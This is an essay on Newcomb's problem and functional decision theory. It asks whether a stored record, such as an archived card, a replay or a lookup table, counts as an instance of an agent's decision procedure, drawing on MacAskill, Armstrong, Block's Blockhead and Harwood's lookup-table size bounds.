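# Recordings, replays and lookup tables as instances of a decision procedure

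## The question and the cases

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print, in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

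Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out some background conditions that the puzzle needs. The predictor is an ordinary part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent then has ample time to think, may reverse an earlier inclination, and cares only about the money from this one episode. The predictor is equally accurate about those who take one box and those who take two.

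Discussions of the problem usually picture the predictor modeling or simulating the agent. Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the agent's thoughts. But suppose the run is already over and the predictor has only a piece of paper.

In the archive case, an agent has a deterministic decision procedure. A decision procedure is the fixed function, or the method for computing it, that takes the agent's situation as input and returns an action. It is deterministic if the same input always yields the same action. (This case is more artificial than Neal's standard problem, which admits only human participants.) A month ago, technicians ran the procedure on exactly the situation the agent is in today, wrote the result ("one box" or "two boxes") on a card, and archived the card. This morning the predictor looked up the card and filled the opaque box to match. The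 predictor has no copy of the procedure and simulates nothing. Clerical slips reverse one card in a hundred, so the predictor is right 99% of the time.

To give the procedure the same input, the technicians had to present the same description, including the statement that the predictor had already filled the boxes. An agent who thinks carefully about this may wonder which of the two occasions it is on. For now, we assume it correctly believes that the real boxes are in front of it.

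Today's choice does not physically change what is written on the card. Does it determine what is written there in some other sense that a rational agent should care about?

### Three theories of choice

The three theories that matter here agree on a good deal. Each directs the agent to maximise expected utility: weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and pick the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an action a, given observations x, as

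EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

The sum is over outcomes o, U(o) is the value of o, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. The disagreement is about how to build that scenario.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action a by conditioning on it. The agent supposes it has learned that it did a, and updates all its beliefs to fit. In the archive case, learning that it had one-boxed would make the agent 99% sure of a full box, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning that it had two-boxed would leave a 1% chance of the million plus a certain $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one box. With an archive of accuracy R, the comparison is R × $1,000,000 against (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing wins whenever R is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance. This reasoning goes wrong in another standard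 case, the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people both fond of smoking and more likely to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An agent following the standard form of EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refusing does nothing to prevent cancer.

In causal decision theory (CDT), the dependence of outcomes on actions is "causal rather than merely evidential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it. The agent imagines changing its act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such a change as do(Act = a). The card is a month old, so the probability p that the opaque box is full is the same whatever the agent does. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The CDT agent therefore takes both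 boxes, and by the same reasoning it smokes, which is sensible. But when it takes both boxes, it usually gets only $1,000, because its procedure also returned "two boxes" a month ago, and in 99 cases out of 100 the card is correct and the opaque box is empty.

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, has the agent ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result. Like CDT, FDT uses Pearl's "do", but it applies it to a variable for the procedure's output instead of one for the physical act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They add that the theory still recommends actions and does not tell agents which algorithm to have. In their diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the procedure's output to the act and to the prediction, and from the prediction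 to the opaque box. When the agent imagines a different output, it therefore imagines a different prediction as well. It expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. No arrow runs from the procedure to the lesion, so the FDT agent smokes. Outside the FDT literature, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds a similar variable to its causal diagrams, representing the theory that the agent follows, and compares it with FDT's.

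EDT and CDT can be applied to the archive case without settling what a card is, because EDT uses only the correlation and CDT uses only the date. An FDT agent has to know whether to draw an arrow from its procedure's output to the card. Its calculations match EDT's if the arrow belongs there and CDT's if it doesn't.

*Functional Decision Theory*, a hostile essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog with the same short title as the paper it attacks, shows how much FDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's method. If the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, FDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor only checks whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed, FDT recommends taking both, however strong the correlation. The card doesn't fit neatly into either case. Nobody runs the algorithm on the morning when the predictor fills the box, but someone did run it to produce the card, so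 the card is not a mere symptom like the professor.

An agent that is unsure about the arrow can still decide. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 essay defending a modified FDT, has the agent weight each supposed link between its decision and the world by the probability that the link is real. In the archive case, let q be the probability that the card depends on the procedure's output. If the card does not depend on it, the chance of a full box is the same for both actions, so that chance drops out of the comparison. One-boxing is therefore better whenever q × $980,000 is more than $1,000, or when q is above roughly 1 in 980. The agent would have to be about 99.9% sure that there is no arrow before taking the second box. This assumes that there is a fact about whether the card depends on the output, which Bentham's Bulldog would deny.

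### Computing the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a predictor from a lesion by a relation they call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems are "computing the same function", the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. In their example, someone enters 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336, the other will too, although no signal passes between them and their designs may differ. A cosmic ray could upset one of the circuits, and this possibility weakens the dependence but does not remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic separately would also build calculators that agreed, so the agreement does not require a shared history, though one might explain it for two calculators on Earth. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the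 journal version of the earlier conference paper, describes implementations of one function as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

The colours of two calculators, by contrast, can be correlated without either depending on the other. Suppose a calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

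Yudkowsky and Soares also put the point in terms of types and tokens, a distinction they take from the philosopher Charles Peirce. The word "box" is a single type, and each printed occurrence is a token. A CDT agent intervenes on the token, this act in this room, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. The FDT agent imagines a different answer to the question its procedure addresses, and so a different result in every process that works out the answer. This leaves open what happens in places that only store the answer.

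On this question, the founding text offers support for both answers. Read strictly, its definition covers only things that compute, and a card in a drawer computes nothing. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the predictor's representation of the agent might be "a set of notes on scratch-paper", and they grant that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is "not literally implementing" the agent's function. They also treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, which would include even a scribe who copies down what a calculator displays. Their statement of what FDT requires doesn't mention computing; it says the agent must imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on its procedure's output. Still, none of these passages quite covers the card, since notes that a predictor reasons with are different from a card that records only a result.

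It helps to distinguish being an instance of a decision procedure from subjunctively depending on one. An *instance* of a decision procedure is a physical process that runs it, as opposed to one that only carries its results. *Subjunctive dependence* is the wider relation, which holds when a thing would differ if the procedure's output differed.

### Two kinds of counterfactual

Topper (2020) argues in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that "if the procedure's output differed" describes something impossible. Let f be the procedure and x the situation, and suppose that f(x) = b. To compare its options, the agent has to ask "What if f(x) = c?" But f is deterministic, so it cannot return c on input x, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 7337. Randomising does not avoid the problem, because an agent that decides to toss a coin has arrived deterministically at the action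 "toss a coin". Before the agent decides, it does not know what f(x) is, and c may seem possible, but Topper counts this as a merely conceptual possibility.

A claim of this kind, about a different output for the same input, is an output counterfactual. An input counterfactual is a claim about what a system would have done if someone had given it a different input, and giving it a different input involves nothing impossible. For example, if someone had entered 6288 + 1049, a working calculator would have displayed 7337.

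The archive case also has input counterfactuals. Suppose the clear box had contained $990,000 and the predictor had been just as accurate. Two-boxing would then have been worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $990,000 = $1,000,000, and one-boxing only $990,000, so even an FDT agent would have taken both boxes. An FDT agent's procedure therefore returns "one box" when the clear box holds $1,000 and "two boxes" when it holds $990,000. Anyone can check this by running the procedure on both inputs, but no run could show what would have been true if the procedure had returned "two boxes" on the $1,000 input.

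The agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a *different* procedure, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this variant and reject it, and the archive case shows the problem. The card came from the procedure the agent actually has. If the agent imagines using another one today, the card is still about the old one, so the agent's choice is no longer connected to the card. To restore the connection, the agent must imagine what the card would be if the old procedure had behaved like the new one, which is the output counterfactual again.

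Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though its falsity may well be a contradiction. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the problem goes deeper, because there is no fact about how one mathematical function would differ in an impossible world where another function differed. The example of mathematicians seems to me to only partly support the view that the difficulty is technical.

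It covers an agent that has not yet decided and does not know its own output. It offers less guidance on what the supposition means once the output is settled, and the contents of a month-old card were settled before deliberation began. Still, the archive case is more favorable to FDT than the examples in Bentham's Bulldog's essay, which involve two similar but distinct algorithms. The archive case involves a single function, and the doubtful step is the one from that function to the card.

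An agent can't use FDT's equations to decide whether to take that step, because the equations require a graph of what depends on what, and the agent has to supply it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

### Six things the predictor might consult

The card is only one sort of record, and the others differ from it in ways that turn out to matter.

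- A **log** is a stored output of one past run, without the steps that led to it. The card is a log.
- A **replay** is a process that passes through the recorded states of a past run, where the record fixes each state and the state before it does not. The philosopher Tim Maudlin's imagined machine Olympia works roughly like this.
- A **re-run** is a fresh execution of the same procedure on the same input, in which each state produces the next.
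- A **one-entry table** pairs a single input with the output that the procedure gave for it.
- A **full compiled table** has a row for every possible input, which the technicians filled in by running the procedure on each. Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imagined conversation machine, relies on stored responses in a similar way.
- A **chance table** is a lookup table whose entries match the agent's outputs although nothing connects them to the agent. Someone might have filled it in by tossing coins.

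| Case | Matches the actual output? | Gives the right output on other inputs? | Do inner steps produce one another? | Derived from the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Replay | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Re-run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-entry table | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Full compiled table | Yes | Yes | No, only a lookup | Yes |
| Chance table | Yes, by luck | Yes, if it is full | No, only a lookup | No |

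The entries assume that no clerical slip has occurred.

The third column shows why the stored items should not all be treated as "mere recordings". If the clear box contains $990,000, the log still contains the words "one box" and the replay still ends in one-boxing, because neither responds to the new input. A one-entry table has no row for that input. The full compiled table does, and the row contains "two boxes", which is what the procedure would return. Nobody could distinguish the full table from the agent by inputs and outputs alone. The full table would have to be enormous, though. If twenty yes-or-no features describe the agent's situation, it needs 1,048,576 rows, and with three hundred it needs about 2 × 10^90.

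A replay and a re-run can look identical from start to finish, but changing an intermediate state can distinguish them. In a re-run, the change may alter the later states and perhaps the final answer, whereas in a replay the next state is still the recorded one.

The table has no column for output counterfactuals because its columns cover only what an investigator could establish by inspecting the artifact, feeding it inputs or tracing its history. Those methods can't establish what the row for today's situation would contain if the procedure had returned a different output for that same input. The full compiled table gets every input right, but the counterfactual is no easier to determine from it than from the card.

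### Instance and dependence

Each of these artifacts raises two separate questions. The instance question is whether the artifact, or the process of consulting it, runs the agent's decision procedure. The dependence question is whether the artifact's contents would differ if the procedure returned a different output.

By FDT's definition, an instance of the procedure depends on it, but it is not obvious that everything that depends on the procedure is an instance of it. The scribe's note is not a calculator, yet Yudkowsky and Soares count it as dependent on the sum. The colour of the calculator in Tokyo, by contrast, is neither an instance of anything relevant nor dependent on the colour of the one in Paris. So someone who denies that a card can run a decision procedure has not yet shown that an FDT agent should ignore the card.

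Whether something counts as an instance also depends on how broadly one defines the agent. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A full compiled table seems to meet that standard, but the card is enough to predict only one choice.

In the archive case, whether the million is in the box depends on what is on the card, regardless of whether anything in the archive counts as an instance of the decision procedure. The question of what counts as an instance also matters to an agent that has begun to wonder which occasion it is on, because only something that runs the procedure could wonder this.

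## Matching outputs is enough

The most permissive view of which records count as instances of a decision procedure relies on the mathematical definition of a function as a pairing of inputs with outputs. The full compiled table pairs the same inputs with the same outputs as the agent's procedure, so it represents the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares base subjunctive dependence on sameness of function. On this view, then, a predictor who consults the table is consulting the agent's own decision function, and the agent should take one box.

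The example of the two calculators supports this reading because it allows the machines to differ in design. Yudkowsky notes in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) that a programmer who needs the products of numbers from 1 to 100 can either write a multiplication routine or store all 10,000 answers in advance. If someone swapped the routine in the Paris calculator for such a table, it would display the same products as before, and it would be odd to say that it and the Tokyo calculator no longer depended on the same arithmetic.

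Two other passages in the founding paper suggest that matching outputs is enough. Critics of one-boxing often complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to a prediction of the decision, not to how the agent reaches it. If the predictor ignores how the agent decides, it is hard to see why a table should have to decide the same way. They also mention that in their preferred version of FDT the agent chooses a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, which is what a full table lists row by row.

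Still, parts of the paper don't fit a lookup table well. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a decision function as "a collection of rules and methods", which is closer to what a programmer would call an algorithm. A table contains conclusions but no reasoning, yet when their FDT agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, it recognizes that both players are following the same course of reasoning and considers how that reasoning should conclude.

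### Function, algorithm and trace

The difference is easier to see in a smaller task, such as adding the whole numbers from 1 to n, for any n up to 100. Here are three ways to get the answer when n is 4.

| Method | Steps when n is 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers one at a time | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 10 |
| Multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result | 4 × 5 = 20, then 20 ÷ 2 = 10 | 10 |
| Look it up in a table of 100 sums | Find row 4, read the entry | 10 |

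All three compute the same *function*, because they give the same answer for every n from 1 to 100. Each uses a different *algorithm*, or step-by-step method. An *execution trace* is the series of states, such as 1, 3, 6, 10, that one run goes through on one input.

A full compiled table is equivalent to the agent if the standard is sameness of function, but not if the algorithm has to be the same, because the agent weighs its options rather than finding a row. The table falls even further short if the traces have to match, because a lookup skips every intermediate state. The replay matches the whole trace of last month's run but doesn't compute the same function as the agent.

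Requiring the same trace would be too strict for FDT. Two calculators of different design have different traces, and so do an agent and a predictor who works from notes. Requiring the same algorithm is more appealing, but whether two programs share an algorithm depends on how finely someone chooses to describe it. Two programs that sort a list by different methods share an algorithm if the description is just "put the list in order". If the description lists every chip instruction, even the same code can count as two algorithms when it runs on two different chips.

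William MacAskill raises a related problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He describes a series of physical processes that starts with something like the smoking lesion and, through tiny changes, becomes more and more like a predictor. At some point in the series, FDT has to switch from recommending taking both boxes to recommending taking only one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

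Engineers could also replace the agent's program with tables, one piece at a time, until a single large table remained. Anyone using a standard based on algorithms would have to say which replacement stopped the system from being an instance of the agent's procedure. The function standard doesn't require this, because none of the replacements changes the input-output map.

The intermediate stages are ordinary programs, too. In a discussion of Alfred Harwood's essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), one commenter describes a program that divides its input by some number and looks up the remainder. Another observes that nearly all real programs mix calculation with lookup.

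Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, answers MacAskill differently in the comments on the critique. He says that any theory that maximises expected utility has switches of this kind. If one action is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change in the numbers reverses the recommendation. Demski's reply seems right about the switch itself, but it doesn't help anyone decide where along the series the switch belongs.

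### The calculator with reversed signs

MacAskill's more serious objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one. When someone enters 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336.

If the minus sign means the same in the foreign country as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two calculators do exactly the same thing in different notation. According to MacAskill, there are only two physical processes, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets the displays. FDT would then recommend taking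 one box on one interpretation of the predictor's machinery and two boxes on another, and nothing would make either interpretation correct.

The objection also applies to the function standard, because whether the two calculators compute the same function depends on what the minus sign means.

MacAskill adds that most accounts of physical computation make the problem worse. On these accounts, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states map onto the algorithm's states, and with enough freedom in choosing the map, many systems run many algorithms. Some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's decision algorithm. The agent would then have to imagine the economy being different whenever it imagined making a different choice.

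In the same comments, Demski agrees that a good account must not have this consequence, but thinks that others need such an account too, because anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computation a brain performs already assumes that there are facts about which computations physical systems perform. This argument shows that the problem is widespread but does not solve it.

### Pragmatic FDT

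In 2026 the decision theorist Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to do without such facts. His pragmatic FDT, applied earlier in the archive case to weigh an uncertain arrow, gives the agent a test for when it may treat part of the world as if it followed the agent's own choice. The theory doesn't define when two algorithms are the same.

The test uses the idea of an isomorphism, a translation that preserves structure. Let f be the agent's input-output map and g the map of some system in the world. Let φ be a reversible translation of f's inputs into g's inputs, and of f's outputs into g's outputs. The two maps are isomorphic if, for every input x,

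φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

Running f and then translating the answer gives the same result as translating the question and then running g. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs. Running the ordinary calculator on 6288 + 1048 gives 7336, which translates to −7336, the number the foreign calculator displays. So the calculators are isomorphic whatever the foreign minus sign means.

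The agent uses this in four steps. It first works out what CDT recommends and the value of following it. It then searches for translations that probably hold between its own decision process and something in the world. For each translation, it looks for the input-output map that would be best if adopting it also made the other system's map match, and discounts that map's value by the chance that the translation is wrong. Finally, it adopts the best map it has found if that beats the CDT baseline, and otherwise follows CDT.

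Armstrong lets φ be partial. Two calculators can give the same answers to sums even though someone could smash one without anything similar happening to the other. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent only needs to know that both will cooperate or both will defect.

The agent finds these correspondences by ordinary means. Some are easy to find, such as a near-exact copy or the same code on another machine, while others take more work, such as two chess programs with different code that always choose the same move. If the agent can't see inside a system, it can test it on many kinds of input and try hard to find one for which the two maps give different outputs. If a person claims to be a reliable predictor, the agent can ask for randomised trials to check that the predictor isn't relying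 on a superficial correlation.

The correspondence must also be exploitable, meaning that the agent has to gain by acting on it. This requires the agent to understand the other system's inputs and outputs and how they affect what the agent cares about. Armstrong uses this requirement to answer the worry about the economy. Nobody has proposed a usable translation between a person's brain and the US economy, so no agent has a reason to act on one. Similarly, a predictor who only checks for a gene gives the agent nothing to exploit, since no one has ever seen the gene change with the decision.

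The archive shows why the reversed signs are harmless. Suppose the technicians wrote the full table in a code that swaps "one box" and "two boxes". If the predictor knows the code, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as before. If the predictor doesn't know the code and reads the entries literally, the agent should two-box, because that is now worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $991,000, while one-boxing leaves a 1% chance of a full box and is worth $10,000. The agent has to know what the predictor does with the entry, but not whether the coded table "really" computes its function or the opposite one.

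This seems to be a good reply to the example of the calculators, but a weaker one to MacAskill's general point. Pragmatic FDT doesn't settle whether a part of the economy mirrors the agent. Under it, the agent should ignore correspondences it can't find or use, so what an agent ought to do depends partly on how good it is at finding them. Armstrong accepts this and says that agents with different abilities may legitimately decide differently.

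### Testing a full table and a single entry

Armstrong doesn't discuss lookup tables, but the test seems to have fairly clear implications for them, and these implications aren't the same for every table.

A full compiled table should pass. The translation is trivial because the table has the same inputs and outputs as the agent. The correspondence is also exploitable, since the predictor fills the box according to the table. The table's lack of inner steps doesn't disqualify it, because Armstrong accepts programs with very different internals.

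The agent can check the table before choosing by running its procedure on other situations and comparing the results with the table's rows. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,575 rows besides today's. If there are two possible actions, a table filled in at random would match the agent on twenty rows only about once in a million times. Agreement on the other rows is strong evidence of agreement on today's, though not a guarantee, because two functions can differ on a single input.

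The one-entry table is harder to classify. Because φ can be partial, a correspondence that covers only today's situation isn't ruled out, and today's situation is the only one that matters to the predictor. But the agent can't use black-box testing to check the correspondence before it chooses. The table has no other rows to compare, and to compare the one row, the agent would need to know its own output, which it learns only by deciding.

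The agent could look for evidence elsewhere by asking the technicians to run the procedure on a situation with $990,000 in the clear box and seeing whether they write "two boxes" on the new card. That would test the technicians and their equipment, which together do have an input-output map. If the agent accepts the card for this reason, it is relying on where the card came from as well as on the match.

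### Is the dependence well defined?

In a hostile essay published shortly before Armstrong's proposal, Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT is too ill defined to recommend anything. Part of this argument is MacAskill's point about algorithms. Another part is an objection to the most obvious repair, which is to replace impossible suppositions with ordinary beliefs. Under this repair, the agent would ask what it would expect to find if it learned that its algorithm returned "one box".

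Bentham's Bulldog points out that this repair brings back EDT's mistake about smoking, since the output "smoke" would be evidence of the lesion. Limiting the repair to what the agent would expect about *other algorithms* doesn't fully solve this, even though a lesion isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, makes that person sicker and more likely to smoke. The agent's output is now evidence about that algorithm's output, so the agent again refuses to smoke for no good reason.

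Pragmatic FDT appears to handle this case. If someone offers the agent a large sum not to smoke, its output will change, but the algorithm that checks for lesions will return what it did before, because the lesion hasn't changed. A search for diverging inputs would quickly find this difference, so the agent would reject the correspondence and smoke. The same search would find no divergence between the agent and the full compiled table, because the table's rows also cover the situations with the large sum.

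But the search only shows that two maps agree across different inputs. Armstrong's agent also assumes that if it returned something else on the *same* input, the other map would too. Black-box testing can't establish that, because output counterfactuals are impossible. Armstrong openly sets such counterfactuals aside and treats the assumption as part of the decision rule. Bentham's Bulldog could fairly ask what justifies the rule, other than that agents who follow it tend to find full boxes.

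A puzzle from the same essay is especially difficult for the function standard. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone who is psychologically identical to the agent until the two meet in a prisoner's dilemma, where the other person defects. If the agent defects too, the two seem to be running the same algorithm, so the agent should have cooperated. If the agent cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so the agent should have defected.

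Something similar happens with the archive. Suppose the full table matches the agent on every row except possibly today's, where the entry is "two boxes", and the agent hasn't seen that entry. The table computes exactly the agent's function if the agent takes both boxes, but a slightly different function if it takes one. So whether the table computes the agent's function depends on the choice that this fact was supposed to guide.

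A defender of FDT can reply that a deterministic agent has only one function, which either matches the table or doesn't, and that the agent can assign a probability to each possibility. This reply helps an agent deciding under uncertainty. But Bentham's Bulldog asks what the agent has most reason to do given all the facts, and the reply helps less with that question.

### Block's machine

The best-known argument that matching outputs is *not* enough comes from the philosophy of mind. Alan Turing proposed that a machine counts as thinking if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't distinguish it from a person. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block improves this proposal before attacking it, defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. Block then describes a machine that has this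 capacity but, in Block's view, no intelligence at all.

1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are enormously many, but the number is finite.
2. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party always responds sensibly, and record them on tape. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
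3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is over.

Block also describes a version that stores a branching tree with only one reply to each sequence of remarks. This version picks no reply at random, so it is a lookup table in the full sense, with the conversation so far as input and the reply as output. The programmers could even work out each reply from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha, which would make the machine very close to a full compiled table of one person.

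According to Block, such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Block compares it to Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The machine also resembles a two-way radio, which produces sensible replies too, except that the programmers finish their work before the judge types anything, whereas the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

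If this is right, two systems with the same input-output map can differ in something as important as whether they think. This may seem to imply that they can also differ in whether they run the agent's decision procedure.

Daniel Dennett suggested resisting the argument by adding a condition to the definition of intelligence, so that a system is intelligent if it gives sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this gives up the original position, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. The condition is also hard to get right. Some version of Block's machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, but human brains might fail if a system has to avoid that growth altogether.

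In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. If he is right, the example doesn't separate behaviour from intelligence. Yudkowsky, writing about consciousness and not intelligence, compares a table compiled from a person's brain to a cellphone, which produces talk about consciousness only because someone is speaking at the other end.

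Some critics object that a test of random length would defeat a machine programmed for a one-hour test. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

### How large would the table be?

The most common complaint is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a conversation of 100 sentences, each of them one of 10^15 meaningful sentences, which makes 10^1500 strings. Yudkowsky does a more modest calculation with Basic English, a simplified form of the language with a vocabulary of 850 words. A conversation of twenty remarks with ten words in each has 200 word positions. With 850 choices for every position, the number of possible conversations is

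850^200 ≈ 7.6 × 10^585

This includes a lot of gibberish, but the number would be far too large even without it. A table for everything a person could see, hear and feel would be larger still, and Yudkowsky notes that it couldn't fit in the universe.

Block's argument targets a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a machine that is only logically possible still works as a counterexample. This defence is less useful in decision theory, where an agent wants to know what to do. If someone tells the agent that a predictor consulted a complete table of a human being's responses, the agent should conclude that it has been misinformed, because such a table could not physically exist.

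Harwood uses the point about size to detect lookup tables. A program that calculates a function stays the same length however many inputs someone tries, while a table has to store something for every input it gets right. So if an investigator knows how long the program inside a black box is, enough correct answers will prove that it isn't a table.

Harwood works out the smallest possible table by allowing its entries to be compressed. Let m be the total number of entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let n_i be the number of times that a particular string i appears among them. Each string gets a code word, and the table must be able to tell where one code word ends and the next begins. A standard result in coding theory, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, limits how short such code words can be. The shortest total comes from giving string i a code word of log₂(m / n_i) bits, so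 the table needs at least

L = Σ n_i × log₂(m / n_i)

bits, where the sum is over the different strings. Strings that appear often get short code words, as in other methods of compression.

In Harwood's example, a black box contains a program 1,000,000 bits long and seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it is given. If all the inputs and outputs are different, every n_i is 1, and the formula becomes m × log₂(m). This reaches 1,000,000 when m is about 63,000. Half of those entries are inputs, so if the box answers correctly for about 31,500 different inputs, it can't contain a lookup table. It might still contain a program for some other function that happens to agree on those inputs.

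Harwood points out that functions with few different outputs are easier to store, and that for a small number of inputs a table may be shorter than the program. Both points apply to the archive. Suppose the agent with twenty yes-or-no features takes one box in half of its 1,048,576 situations. By Harwood's formula, each input needs 21 bits and each output 2, which comes to about 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes. Many programs are longer than that. A programmer could make the table smaller by listing the situations in a fixed order and storing only the one-bit output for each, which takes 128 kilobytes. Harwood's bound doesn't cover such a list, because it assumes the table also stores its inputs.

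A full table is absurd for Aunt Bertha but practical for a simple agent. In between, the table soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows, while the program may stay the same length. When a commenter suggests that calculating a function is just a very good way to compress a table, Harwood agrees that there is little interesting difference between two programs that give the same output for every possible input. The difference matters to the function standard because a real table has a limited number of rows, and its answers for inputs outside them are wrong or missing.

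### Does Block's conclusion carry over?

Even if Block is right that a lookup table can't think, it doesn't follow that an agent should ignore the table when deciding how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

The predictor needs only the right row from the table, so the table doesn't have to be intelligent. If the full compiled table agrees with the agent in every situation, a predictor who uses it will be as accurate as one who runs the agent's whole program. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares use a pair of pocket calculators as their main example of subjunctive dependence, though few people believe that a pocket calculator understands arithmetic.

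Another of Block's examples makes the conclusion even harder to apply here. Block imagines a computer that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body, and that could control a robot to behave exactly as the person would in any situation. Block suspects, without fully arguing for it, that this computer isn't intelligent either, because when the person does philosophy, the computer only calculates where the particles go. But a near-perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem might use just this sort of computer. If a lack of intelligence were enough to remove the arrow, the FDT agent would have to take both boxes even when facing about the most accurate predictor anyone could describe.

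Block's argument has more force on the instance question. If a decision procedure is a method, including the weighing of options and the steps by which one thought leads to another, then a lookup table doesn't run it. The table stores the results without carrying out the method, which is also why it doesn't think. Anyone who still calls the table an instance has to say that the procedure is only the function, and then "runs" means only "gives the right outputs". That usage is coherent, but an agent wondering which occasion it is on would be unlikely to take seriously the idea that it might be a lookup table.

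For a full lookup table, the view that matching outputs is enough explains dependence fairly well, but it explains poorly what makes something an instance of a decision procedure.

### One input

Most of this defence does not apply to the card. The full table counted as an instance of the decision procedure because it matched the agent's outputs in a million situations, and the card matches them in only one.

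Very different procedures can return the same output on a single input. An FDT agent's procedure returns "one box" when the clear box holds $1,000, as it does today, and "two boxes" when it holds $990,000. A constant function that always returns "one box" gives the same output today, so nothing on the card could show which of the two it came from.

Translations make this worse. With two actions and one situation, there are only two possible tables, "one box" and "two boxes". Swapping the labels turns either into the other, so by the formal definition every one-entry table is isomorphic to every agent with two options. The definition needs at least two inputs to distinguish anything. Adding the situation with $990,000 gives four possible tables, which fall into two groups under relabelling, those that give the same answer in both situations and those that give different answers. The constant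 function belongs to the first group and the FDT agent to the second.

Armstrong's requirement that a correspondence be exploitable rules out most of these matches, because the predictor has to use the matching object and the agent has to gain from acting on the match. But the requirement's form alone doesn't rule out all of them. Suppose the archive's founder painted "one box" over the door a century ago, and this predictor fills the opaque box according to the sign. If the agent takes one box, its output matches the sign. But the box is full either way, and an agent that takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000, so any sensible version of FDT should recommend taking both.

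The sign and the card show the same two words, and both would still show them if the clear box held $990,000. If a match on today's input is enough, then the sign counts as the agent's decision function, as does the card. Requiring a match on other inputs excludes them both.

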